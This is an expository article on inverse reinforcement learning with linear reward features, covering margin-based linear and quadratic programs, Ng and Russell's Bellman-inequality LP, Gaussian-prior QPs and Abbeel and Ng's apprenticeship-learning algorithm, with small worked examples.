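# Inverse reinforcement learning with linear reward features and margin constraints

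## Inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of using a person's or machine's behaviour to infer the reward they seem to pursue. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, which is a numerical score for each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, the behaviour is given, usually as recordings of someone driving a car or flying a model helicopter, and the reward is unknown. Researchers call whoever produced the recordings the *expert* or *demonstrator*, even when the performance was far from perfect.

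The earliest IRL algorithms treat the reward as a weighted sum of features that the designer specifies in advance, such as speed or distance to the car ahead. They use linear or quadratic programming to look for weights under which the expert's behaviour scores better than the alternatives by a clear margin.

### Copying actions or inferring a reward

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as their motivating example. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. To write this as a reward, someone has to give each consideration a weight and so decide, for example, how much following distance one lane change is worth. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could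 specify such a reward with confidence. Designers in this position tend to adjust the weights by hand repeatedly, watching what the machine does each time. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, described the same problem with outdoor mobile robots, where the designer often knows which path the robot should take but has great difficulty specifying costs that would make a planner choose it.

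One way around the difficulty is to copy the expert's actions without using a reward. This approach, *behavioural cloning*, treats each recorded moment as a training example and fits a function from situations to actions. It can work, as in ALVINN, a 1980s Carnegie Mellon project in which a neural network with one hidden layer of five units learned to drive a vehicle from camera images (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018, *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*).

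A policy that copies an expert becomes unreliable outside the situations the expert demonstrated. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* how this happens even when the task stays the same. A small error takes the machine into a state that the recordings barely cover, where another error is more likely, and the errors compound. In their example, a robot has seen an expert's routes and has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy may reproduce the expert's turn at a particular junction, but it offers little guidance at a junction the expert never passed. If the robot has inferred a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that weren't in the demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng observe that replaying the expert's trajectory on a highway would fail outright because the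 traffic is different each time.

These examples rest on the general claim that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", which Abbeel and Ng take to be a founding presupposition of reinforcement learning. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the reward can be expected to transfer. Even a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcome of each action, can make a learned policy useless, and there is no straightforward way to repair it. But the reward still applies, so a planner can compute a new policy from it.

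The claim holds only if the inferred reward captures what the expert cared about, and a reward can fit the recordings without doing so. Turning a reward into behaviour also requires a model of how the world responds to actions, or a way of learning by trial, and then computing a policy. Osa and colleagues therefore choose between a reward and a direct mapping from situations to actions according to which describes the behaviour more compactly. The direct mapping is often shorter, but the reward may be shorter for deliberate behaviour with a long planning horizon.

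### Decision processes, policies and linear rewards

The usual model of sequential choice is the *Markov decision process* (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that give the chance of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a distribution p₀ over starting states, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ in [0, 1). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In the driving case, a state might record the car's lane, its speed and the positions of nearby cars, and the actions are to steer left, steer right or stay in lane. An IRL problem supplies all of this except the reward and adds the expert's demonstrations.

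A *policy* π is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Its *value* is the expected discounted total of reward:

V(π) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …]

The expectation E averages over the randomness in the starting state, the transitions, and the policy, if it randomises. Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite. With γ = 0.9, for instance, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. A policy is *optimal* when no other policy has a higher value.

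The linear assumption enters through the reward. The designer chooses k *reward features* φ₁, …, φₖ, which are known numerical properties of a state or of a state-action pair. For driving, Abbeel and Ng suggest features that indicate whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is then

R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + wₖφₖ(s, a) = w · φ(s, a)

where the numbers w₁, …, wₖ are the unknown *reward weights*. A sensible driver would have a large negative weight on collisions and a small positive one on the middle lane. The restriction is milder than it looks, since a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state, such as the square of the speed. But the designer has to think of it beforehand, and no choice of weights can make up for a missing feature.

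The *feature expectations* μ(π) of a policy are the expected discounted totals of the features, one number per feature. With γ = 0.9, a car that spends every step in the middle lane has a feature expectation of 10 for that feature. A car that spends its first three steps elsewhere and then stays in the middle lane has 7.29. The weights depend neither on time nor on chance, so they come outside the sum and the expectation:

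V(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ, aₜ)]

= w · E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ)] = w · μ(π)

A policy's value is the dot product of the reward weights and the policy's feature expectations, and most methods in this family rely on this identity. Two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under any choice of weights, even if they behave differently from moment to moment. An observer can estimate the expert's feature expectations by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories, without knowing the expert's reward or policy.

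A finer description of behaviour is the *occupancy measure* ρ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that a policy visits state s and takes action a there. Multiplying each entry by the features of that state-action pair and adding up gives the feature expectations, and multiplying by the reward gives the value. Ratliff and colleagues work with these quantities under the name of state-action frequency counts. Not every table of non-negative numbers is a possible occupancy measure, because visits have to come from somewhere. For every state s′,

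Σₐ ρ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′ | s, a) ρ(s, a)

The left side is the discounted visits to s′, and the right side is the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from the previous step. These *flow constraints* and the value are both linear in ρ.

### Three routes and the zero reward

A small example shows what makes IRL difficult. A robot chooses once among three routes, each scored for speed and safety. Route A is fast and unsafe, with scores (1, 0). Route B is slow and safe, with scores (0, 1). Route C does fairly well on both, with scores (0.75, 0.75). The expert takes C. Because the robot makes only one decision, the sum over time has a single undiscounted term, and each route's feature expectations are its scores.

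If the expert chose optimally, the true weights satisfy w · μ(expert) ≥ w · μ(π) for every policy π. One could try to recover the weights by solving these inequalities. The table shows each route's value under four candidate pairs of weights, with the weight on speed first.

| Route | Scores (speed, safety) | Weights (0, 0) | Weights (0.7, 0.3) | Weights (0.3, 0.7) | Weights (0.9, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
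| A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| C | (0.75, 0.75) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The expert's choice rules out the weights (0.9, 0.1), under which A would have been better, but not (0, 0). When every weight is zero, all routes have value zero, so all of them are optimal and each inequality holds as 0 ≥ 0. These weights would explain an expert who took A equally well. Gammelli and colleagues point out that in any MDP, the zero reward satisfies the inequalities for all policies and does not favour any of them.

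More data would not remove the ambiguity. Stuart Russell noted in 1998 that the problem is ill-posed even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, according to Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Ruling out the all-zero reward is not enough either. The weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) both put C first, but if a landslide closes route C, the robot will take A under one pair and B under the other. A main reason for inferring a reward was to transfer it to new conditions, and here the robot's choice depends entirely on which of two equally good explanations the method returns. Every IRL method therefore needs a rule for choosing among the often large set of rewards that fit the behaviour.

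### Margins, linear programs and quadratic programs

This family of methods is defined by a preference for weights that give the expert a clearly higher value than the alternatives. The *margin* is the amount by which the expert's value exceeds that of an alternative under the inferred reward. With weights (0.5, 0.5), route C has value 0.75 and the other two have 0.5, so the margin is 0.25. Zero weights give a margin of zero, so requiring a positive margin excludes them. The size of the weights must also be limited, because scaling them up can increase the margin without bound. Weights of (5, 5) rank the routes exactly as (0.5, 0.5) does but give a margin of 2.5.

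The idea is closely related to the *support vector machine*, a method for classifying data. Given two groups of labelled points, a support vector machine separates them with the flat boundary that is farthest from the nearest points on either side. A new point that lies a little off from its group will then probably still fall on the correct side. Abbeel and Ng make the connection explicit by treating the expert's feature expectations as a point with one label and those of other policies as points with the opposite label. The reward weights then give the direction perpendicular to the boundary.

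The analogy with classification helps more to calculate a reward than to justify it. Fresh data can show that a wide margin improved a classifier's predictions, but nothing in a set of demonstrations implies that the expert's own weights are the ones with the widest margin. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) chose the reward that best distinguishes the observed policy from the others, and presented their criteria as "natural heuristics".

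Once the feature expectations are known, requiring the expert to outperform other policies by a given margin places linear inequalities on the weights. The type of optimisation problem then depends largely on how the method limits the size of the weights. If it caps each weight, or the sum of their absolute values, the problem can be written as a *linear program* (LP), which maximises or minimises a linear objective under linear constraints. If it limits the Euclidean length of the weight vector, one can fix the required margin at 1 and minimise the sum of the squared weights. This gives a *quadratic program* (QP), which also has linear constraints but has an objective containing squares and products of the unknowns.

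These LPs and QPs are *convex*. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. When a problem minimises a convex function over a convex set, every local optimum is also global, so a solver that finds no nearby improvement has found a best answer and can prove it. Different solvers given the same data and constraints will therefore reach the same optimal score, up to rounding. They may return different weights for an LP, where several weight vectors can tie for the best score, but when the objective is to minimise a sum of squares, only one weight vector is optimal.

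A *neural reward model* computes the reward with a neural network instead of a fixed list of features and weights. The designer does not have to think of every relevant feature. However, training the network is generally not a convex problem, so the result can depend on the starting point, and there is no short list of weights to read.

### From Russell's question to robot routes

Researchers were trying to recover objectives from behaviour before the name IRL existed. Osa and colleagues trace the related field of inverse optimal control to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1964. Operations researchers developed a parallel literature on *inverse optimisation*. *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) defines this as the reverse of ordinary optimisation, with decisions as the input and an objective or a set of constraints as the output. Burton and Toint used it in 1992 to estimate the costs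 of road-like links from observed shortest paths. In 2001 Ahuja and Orlin showed that the inverse of a linear program can itself be a linear program. This result is directly relevant to IRL because finding the best policy in a finite MDP with a known reward is also a linear program, which maximises value over occupancy measures subject to flow constraints.

In 1998 Russell posed the question of how to infer a reward from demonstrated behaviour in reinforcement learning. According to Arora and Doshi, one use he had in mind was modelling human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to specify by hand. Two years later Ng and Russell published three algorithms and described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. In 2004 Abbeel and Ng changed the goal to performing about as well as the expert under the expert's true reward, without promising to recover that reward. In 2006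 Ratliff and colleagues applied margins to route planning for outdoor robots, using features from terrain maps.

Neural reward models followed about a decade later. Wulfmeier and colleagues approximated rewards with convolutional networks, and Finn and colleagues applied neural networks to inverse optimal control in robotics. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction in The Gradient, lists both among the early examples.

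## Reward inference as a linear or quadratic program over the Bellman inequalities

The first of Ng and Russell's three algorithms assumes that the observer knows the expert's action in each of the MDP's n states and the transition probabilities of every action. The reward depends only on the state, so it is a vector R of n unknown numbers. This is a linear reward with one feature per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, so the weights are the rewards themselves.

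Ng and Russell's condition checks that the expert's policy is optimal using one inequality for each state and each alternative action. A 16 × 16 grid with five actions has 256 states, so the condition needs 1,024 inequalities. Comparing the expert's policy with every other policy would be infeasible, because the grid has 5²⁵⁶ deterministic policies, a number with 179 digits.

### When a known policy is optimal

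Let P_E be the n × n matrix whose row i holds the probabilities of moving from state i to each state when the expert acts. Let P_a be the corresponding matrix for someone who takes action a everywhere. The value of a state under the expert's policy is its reward plus the discounted value of wherever the expert goes next. Written for all states at once, with I for the identity matrix,

V = R + γP_E V, and therefore V = (I − γP_E)⁻¹R

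Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the rest from the *Bellman optimality condition*. According to this condition, a policy is optimal exactly when nobody can gain, in any state, by taking a different action once and then returning to the policy. Taking action a once in state i yields Rᵢ plus γ times entry i of P_a V, and the expert's own action yields Rᵢ plus γ times entry i of P_E V. The immediate reward is the same on both sides and drops out. What remains is P_E V ≥ P_a V, or

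(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

where the inequality applies to each entry separately. In states where the expert takes action a anyway, the entry is zero and the inequality holds trivially.

The inverse matrix equals I + γP_E + γ²P_E² + …, so its entry in row i and column j is the expected discounted number of visits to state j by an expert who starts in state i. Multiplying this matrix by R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. Row i of P_E − P_a gives the change in the probability of reaching each next state from state i when the expert's action replaces a. Entry i of the full product is therefore the expected value of the next state under the expert's action minus its expected value under action a.

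The condition is necessary and sufficient for the expert's policy to be optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) point out in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if every inequality for an alternative action is strict, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. Any reward that is the same in every state, including zero, satisfies the condition with equality, because each row of P_E − P_a sums to zero.

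### The linear program

The matrices consist of known numbers, so the inequalities are linear in R. To choose among the solutions, Ng and Russell proposed to

maximise Σᵢ minₐ [(P_E − P_a)(I − γP_E)⁻¹R]ᵢ − λ Σᵢ |Rᵢ|

subject to the optimality condition and −R_max ≤ Rᵢ ≤ R_max. The minimum runs over the actions that the expert does not take in state i, so the first sum adds up the gaps between the expert's action and the next best. The second sum is an *L1 penalty*, which charges for the absolute size of the rewards at a rate λ ≥ 0 that the user sets. The bound R_max keeps the objective finite.

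The minimum and the absolute values are not linear, but two extra variables per state can replace them. The first must be no larger than any of the state's gaps, and the second must be at least as large as both Rᵢ and −Rᵢ. The program maximises the sum of the first variables minus λ times the sum of the second. At the optimum each variable equals its bound, so the first is the smallest gap and the second is the absolute reward.

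Ng and Russell's first test used a 5 × 5 grid where the agent walks from the lower left corner to the upper right, and each move has a 30 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Shaz-5, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, reimplemented the test and obtained a reward close to the true one.

### A two-state example

Suppose there are two states and two actions, *stay* and *switch*, which always work. The expert switches in state 1 and stays in state 2, so the expert goes to state 2 and remains there. The matrices, with rows separated by semicolons, are

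P_E = [0 1; 0 1], P_stay = [1 0; 0 1], P_switch = [0 1; 1 0]

and the values are V₁ = R₁ + γR₂/(1 − γ) and V₂ = R₂/(1 − γ). In state 1 the alternative is to stay, which leads to state 1 instead of state 2, so the condition is V₂ − V₁ ≥ 0. In state 2 the alternative is to switch, and the condition is the same. Subtracting the two values gives

V₂ − V₁ = R₂ − R₁

so the expert is optimal exactly when R₂ ≥ R₁. The discount factor has disappeared because an expert who starts in state 1 collects R₁ once and from then on receives the same rewards as one who started in state 2.

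With rewards between −1 and 1, the LP maximises 2(R₂ − R₁) − λ(|R₁| + |R₂|). Raising R₂ above zero by one unit adds 2 to the gap term and λ to the penalty, and so does lowering R₁ below zero by one unit. The solution (R₁, R₂) is therefore (−1, +1) when λ < 2 and (0, 0) when λ > 2. When λ = 2, every allowed reward with R₁ ≤ 0 ≤ R₂ is optimal.

The reward (0, +1) explains the expert's behaviour with only one non-zero value, but no penalty makes it the unique answer. If the user requires rewards to be non-negative, the LP returns (0, +1) for every λ below 2. The apparent dislike of state 1 in the first answer came from the user's choice of bounds, and the expert's behaviour gives no evidence for it.

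### Features and recorded trajectories

A table of rewards is impractical when there are very many states, so Ng and Russell's second algorithm returns to the linear reward w · φ(s). Let μ_E(s) be the expert's feature expectations when starting from state s. The value of that state is w · μ_E(s), and the optimality condition becomes

w · (E[μ_E(s′) | s, expert's action] − E[μ_E(s′) | s, a]) ≥ 0

for every state s and alternative a. The unknowns are now a handful of weights, but an infinite state space still produces infinitely many inequalities. The algorithm checks them only on a finite sample of states.

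The designer's features may also be unable to express any useful reward under which the expert is optimal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the remedy as replacing the strict requirement with a soft penalty. In the version in Martin's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a positive gap of x counts as x in the objective and a negative one counts as 2x. This function is the smaller of x and 2x, so adding an extra variable, as before, keeps the problem linear. Bounds on the weights keep it finite.

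The third algorithm is for an observer who has only recorded trajectories. It proceeds in rounds:

1. Estimate the expert's feature expectations from the recordings, and those of an arbitrary starting policy by simulating it.
2. Solve an LP for bounded weights that give the expert the largest total advantage over the policies collected so far, again counting shortfalls double.
3. Compute a policy that is optimal for the resulting reward, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

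This algorithm compares whole policies instead of single actions, an approach Abbeel and Ng later developed. It must solve a reinforcement learning problem in every round. According to the Brown University slides, the original procedure is "not very practical/efficient" but an important first step.

### Two ways to a quadratic program

The LP becomes a QP if the user fixes the size of the margin and penalises the squares of the weights. Dong (2026), in *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a version with *slack*, which allows the expert's action to miss the margin at a price:

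minimise ½ Σⱼ wⱼ² + C Σ ξ(s, a)

subject to, with e for the expert's action in state s,

V(s) = R(s, e) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, e) V(s′)

V(s) ≥ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) + 1 − ξ(s, a)

ξ(s, a) ≥ 0

The program has one equation for each state and one margin inequality for each pair of a state and an alternative action. The equations define the expert's values, which are now unknowns alongside the weights, so there is no matrix to invert. The reward can also depend on the action. The slack ξ(s, a) is the amount by which the expert's advantage over action a falls short of 1, and C sets the penalty on it. Dong presents this as a normalised form of Ng and Russell's idea, which they had formulated as an LP.

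In the two-state example, both margin inequalities reduce to γ(R₂ − R₁) ≥ 1 − ξ. With γ = 0.9, the QP returns (R₁, R₂) ≈ (−0.56, +0.56) for any slack penalty C above 0.31. Below that threshold it returns (−1.8C, +1.8C), so the rewards shrink gradually as C decreases, whereas the LP solution jumps from its bounds to zero.

A required margin can make the inferred reward favor one of two equally good actions. In an open grid, for example, going up first or right first may be equally good, and Ng and Russell's inequalities allow for that. If a program requires an advantage of 1 over every action the expert did not take, its solution must either incur a slack penalty or use a reward that makes one route better than the other. The LP's objective also favors such a reward, because it increases with the gap between the expert's action and the alternatives, even when the actions are equally good.

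In 2011 Qiao and Beling, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, reached a QP from probability theory. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer describes plausible rewards by a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. The covariance can express, for instance, a belief that neighbouring states have similar rewards. The observed actions then have probability 1 under any reward that makes them all optimal, and 0 under any other. By Bayes' rule, the updated distribution is the original Gaussian cut off at the Bellman inequalities. Its most probable point minimises the negative logarithm of the Gaussian density:

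minimise ½ (R − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (R − m)

subject to the optimality condition and bounds on R. With a zero mean and equal, independent variances this is a sum of squared rewards, so the Gaussian prior supplies a reason for the squared penalty.

But the inferred reward depends more on the prior than the derivation suggests. In the two-state example, a prior centred on (0, 0) with equal variances makes (0, 0) the most probable reward that satisfies R₂ ≥ R₁. A prior centred on (0.5, 0) gives (0.25, 0.25), under which every policy is optimal, and one centred on (0, 1) gives (0, 1). Qiao and Beling exclude ties by making the inequalities strict, but in the first two cases a solver can then get arbitrarily close to the tie without reaching a best answer. A workable program therefore has to require some positive gap, whose size is again the user's choice. Requiring R₂ − R₁ ≥ 1 with a zero mean gives (−0.5,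 +0.5).

### What the two penalties favour

The effect of the penalty is clearest when the constraints are held fixed. Komanduru and Honorio propose a *hard-margin* LP, which minimises the total absolute reward while requiring every gap to be at least 1. In the two-state example, (−1, 0), (−0.5, +0.5) and (0, +1) tie because each has a total absolute reward of 1. Minimising the sum of squares under the same constraints selects (−0.5, +0.5).

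When one weight contributes more to the margin than another, the L1 penalty favors the one that contributes more. Suppose the constraint is 2w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. Minimizing the sum of absolute values gives (0.5, 0), which uses only the more effective feature, while minimizing the sum of squares gives (0.4, 0.2), which uses both. Dong explains the difference geometrically. Weight vectors of a given L1 size form a diamond with its corners on the axes, where some weights are zero, and an LP tends to find its optimum at a corner. Vectors with a given sum of squares form a circle, which has no corners.

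A sparse reward is easier to interpret, but reinforcement learning may be slower with it. Qiao and Beling tested this on grids where a move went in the intended direction with probability 0.65. Given the expert's complete policy, their QP and Ng and Russell's linear method both found rewards that reproduced it. They timed how long reinforcement learning took to find a policy from each reward, averaged over 50 simulations. On a 10 × 10 grid, it took 2.06 seconds with the QP's rewards and 2.61 seconds with the linear method's. On a 30 × 30 grid, it took 64.3 and 75.1 seconds, respectively. Qiao and Beling suggest that their rewards give the learner additional feedback along the way. But the two methods differ in more than the penalty, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from it.

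When observations were incomplete, they replaced the table of rewards with a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions that predicts the reward in unseen states from similar ones. The fitting problem is still convex but is no longer a quadratic program. With few recorded trajectories, learners using the Gaussian process rewards reached the expert's goal more often than learners using the linear method's rewards. Learning on the 30 × 30 grid took 35.1 seconds.

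### The 2025 restatement

Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) returned to Ng and Russell's LP in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* because they wanted reproducible rewards for neuroscience and psychology, where later analyses may depend on the estimated reward. They rewrote the LP for CVXPY, a Python library that accepts an optimisation problem in nearly mathematical notation and passes it to a solver. The program is about thirty lines long, and the user supplies the transition matrices, the discount factor, R_max and λ.

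Zhu and colleagues also derive a formula for a threshold on λ above which the penalty outweighs every possible gain in the gaps and the LP returns zero. The formula gives 2 in the two-state example, as above. The derivation leaves out the Bellman inequalities, so in other problems the LP may already return zero at a smaller λ. Their code avoids this by finding the threshold through bisection, solving the full program at each step. It stops at a λ just below the threshold, where they expect the simplest non-zero reward. R_max does not need tuning, because changing it only rescales the answer.

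The other addition handles experts who pursue several goals in turn. An expert may go left through a corridor in the morning and right in the afternoon, and no single informative reward may make both optimal. The original LP then tends to return a reward of zero. Zhu and colleagues divide the recording into segments with one goal each and solve a separate LP for each segment, using only the states visited in it. They delete transitions to other states and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. If an action has no transitions left, they treat it as staying put.

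They ran two experiments on a desktop processor:

| | 16 × 16 grid | 48 × 48 grid, moving reward |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Optimal action in every state | One trajectory of 2,022 actions, already divided into segments |
| Agreement with the true reward | Cosine similarity 0.85 | Highest estimated reward at the true location in every segment |
| Agreement with the expert's actions | 94% of states | 94% of steps |
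| Solving time | 1.65 seconds | 0.43 seconds in total, about 9 milliseconds per segment |

In the first experiment, the constraints guarantee that the expert's policy is optimal under the recovered reward, so the 6 per cent of mismatched actions must be ties or rounding errors. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, is an imperfect score because adding a constant to every reward changes the score without changing any policy. Zhu and colleagues say that other methods generally need minutes on grids of this size, but they did not time any of them.

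In the second experiment, the expert is a snake that chases one reward at a time, and a new reward appears when it reaches the old one. The task is easier than it looks because each segment ends at the rewarded square, so an observer could find the reward by noting the snake's last position in the segment. The result shows that the segmented LP works when the segment boundaries are correct, but the experiment doesn't test how boundary errors would affect the inferred rewards.

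### What the observer has to know

All the programs that compare single actions need the transition probabilities of actions the expert did not take, and recordings of the expert contain little or no information about these. An observer who watches the two-state expert leave state 1 every time never sees what staying there does. The observer has to get a model of the environment from elsewhere or try the other actions.

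Komanduru and Honorio tested Ng and Russell's LP and their own hard-margin LP using transition probabilities estimated from samples. They generated small random MDPs with a discount factor of 0.1, estimated the probabilities from trajectories with randomly chosen actions, and checked whether the expert's policy was optimal for each LP's reward under the true probabilities. With enough samples, the hard-margin LP succeeded in almost every trial, while Ng and Russell's LP often failed. The likely reason is that Ng and Russell's LP maximises the sum of the gaps and allows a gap of zero in any one state, where even a small error in the model can make it negative. The hard-margin LP requires a positive gap in every state.

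The number of samples sufficient for their guarantee grows roughly as n²/β², where β is the smallest gap under the best reward when the absolute rewards add up to 1. In the two-state example β is 1, but in their experiments it was about 0.0032. With that β, five states and five actions, their formula gives over 100 million samples as sufficient for 95 per cent confidence in a correct reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the same β, the number is about 70,000 times as large. Fewer samples may be enough. In *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Komanduru and Honorio showed that the number any method needs in the hardest cases grows at least as fast as n log n.

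The observer also needs the expert's action in every state, or a substitute for it. Even when the program uses only a sample of states, the observer must predict what the expert would do after leaving them, because μ_E depends on all of the expert's later behavior. Qiao and Beling mention averaging the transition probabilities over all actions in unobserved states, which assumes the expert acts at random there, but they call this naive. The segmented LP of Zhu and colleagues avoids this assumption by omitting unvisited states, so it estimates no reward for them.

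## Separating the expert from other policies by a margin

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needs much less information about the expert than Ng and Russell's linear programs. It uses the demonstrations only to estimate the expert's feature expectations μ_E, so the observer does not have to know what the expert would do in any particular state. The algorithm also needs a *planner* (a method for computing an optimal policy from given reward weights) and a way to calculate or simulate that policy's feature expectations. Both require a model or simulator of the environment.

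To guarantee that the learned policy's value is close to the expert's, Abbeel and Ng assume that every feature lies between 0 and 1 and that the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1. The reward for a single step then lies between −1 and 1.

### The algorithm

The procedure runs in rounds:

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging the discounted feature totals over the recorded trajectories. Pick any starting policy and compute its feature expectations.
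2. Find the weights, with Euclidean length at most 1, that maximise the expert's smallest lead over the policies found so far. This smallest lead is the margin t.
3. If t is no larger than a chosen tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for these weights, add its feature expectations to the collection and return to step 2.

Step 2 is the inverse reinforcement learning part. Written out, it is to

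maximise t

subject to w · μ_E ≥ w · μⱼ + t for every policy j found so far, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1

Ng and Russell's third algorithm also collected policies round by round, but it maximised the expert's total lead over them, so a large lead over one policy could make up for a small lead over another. The margin method maximises the smallest lead instead.

In the route example, A scores (1, 0) for speed and safety, B scores (0, 1), and C, which the expert takes, scores (0.75, 0.75). Suppose the algorithm starts from A. Subtracting A's scores from the expert's gives (−0.25, 0.75), and the unit vector of reward weights in that direction gives the expert the largest possible lead over A.

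| Round | Policies found so far | Weights (speed, safety) | Margin | Values of A, B and C | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (−0.32, 0.95) | 0.79 | −0.32, 0.95, 0.47 | B |
| 2 | A, B | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.35 | 0.71, 0.71, 1.06 | C |
| 3 | A, B, C | Not unique | 0 | | Stop |

In round 3 the collection contains a policy with exactly the expert's scores, so no weights give the expert a positive lead over it. The best possible margin is 0, and zero weights achieve it, as does every weight vector of length at most 1 under which C is at least as good as A and B. A user who takes the weights from the last program may therefore get all zeros. The round 2 weights are the ones that produced route C.

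The comparison has to include the earlier policies as well as the latest one. If round 2 compared the expert only with B, the weights would be (0.95, −0.32) and the best policy would be A again. The algorithm would alternate between A and B and never reach C. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Paul Christiano describes the weights as a classifier trained to distinguish the expert from the learner, and says that if it trains only against the learner's current strategy, the classifier and learner can cycle indefinitely.

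### The norm constraint and the support vector machine

With two features, the weights that satisfy ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 fill a disc. Linear constraints can describe only regions with flat sides, so step 2 is not an LP.

A change of variables turns it into a QP. As long as the margin is positive, one can divide the weights by it and write v = w/t. The problem is then to

minimise ½ Σᵢ vᵢ²

subject to v · (μ_E − μⱼ) ≥ 1 for every policy j found so far

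The required lead is now fixed at 1, and the margin is 1 divided by the length of v. In the route example, the first QP gives v = (−0.4, 1.2), with length 1.26 and margin 0.79, and the second gives v = (2, 2), with length 2.83 and margin 0.35. The third QP has no solution because no weights give the expert a lead of 1 over an identical policy, so a program in this form should treat an infeasible QP as a signal to stop. The choice of 1 is arbitrary. *Learning from Failures* (2025), a paper on language models, notes that rescaling the required margin and the weights together does not affect the solution.

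This is also the QP of the support vector machine that separates μ_E from the other policies' feature expectations. The machine finds the shortest vector v and an offset b such that v · μ_E + b ≥ 1 and v · μⱼ + b ≤ −1 for every j. Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives v · (μ_E − μⱼ) ≥ 2. Conversely, any v that satisfies this inequality for every j also satisfies the first two with b = 1 − v · μ_E. The two problems therefore differ only by a factor of 2 in the length of v, and Abbeel and Ng point out that any support vector machine solver can carry out step 2.

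Training a support vector machine on separable data is equivalent to finding the nearest points of the two classes' convex hulls, as *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) explains. The *convex hull* of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Here one class contains only the expert, so step 2 finds the weighted average of the collected feature expectations that is nearest to μ_E. The reward weights point from that average towards μ_E, and the margin t is the distance between the two points.

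In round 2 the nearest average is (0.5, 0.5), halfway between A and B, and its distance from C is 0.35. A support vector machine would give half this number, because its margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest points, and the boundary lies midway between the hulls. *An Iterative Geometric Approach to Optimizing Separating Hyperplanes* (2026) uses this standard definition.

If step 2 instead limited the sum of the absolute weights to 1, it would be an LP, and the margin would measure distance by the largest difference in any single feature. Abbeel and Ng use the absolute sum in their assumption about the true weights but the Euclidean length in the algorithm. The search still covers every weight vector that the assumption allows, because a vector's Euclidean length never exceeds the sum of its absolute values.

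### Why close feature expectations are enough

Suppose a policy π has feature expectations within ε of the expert's, so that ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε. Then for every weight vector w whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

|V(π) − V(π_E)| = |w · μ(π) − w · μ_E|

= |w · (μ(π) − μ_E)|

≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂

≤ ε

The first line uses the definition of value as the dot product of weights and feature expectations. The third line uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last line holds because ‖w‖₂ is at most 1. The argument holds for any such weights, including the expert's unknown true weights, and it doesn't assume that the expert acts optimally.

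The values here are averages over the starting states, so a policy can match the expert on average and still do badly from a rare starting state. Gammelli and colleagues avoid this by making it the goal for the policy's feature expectations to be close to the expert's from every starting state.

When the algorithm stops, the collection may not contain any single policy that satisfies the condition. A small margin means only that some average of the collected feature expectations is close to μ_E. Suppose route C is closed and the expert tosses a coin each day to choose between A and B, so that μ_E is (0.5, 0.5). Starting from A, the algorithm finds B in the first round. The margin then falls to 0 because μ_E is the average of the feature expectations of A and B, even though each is 0.71 away from μ_E.

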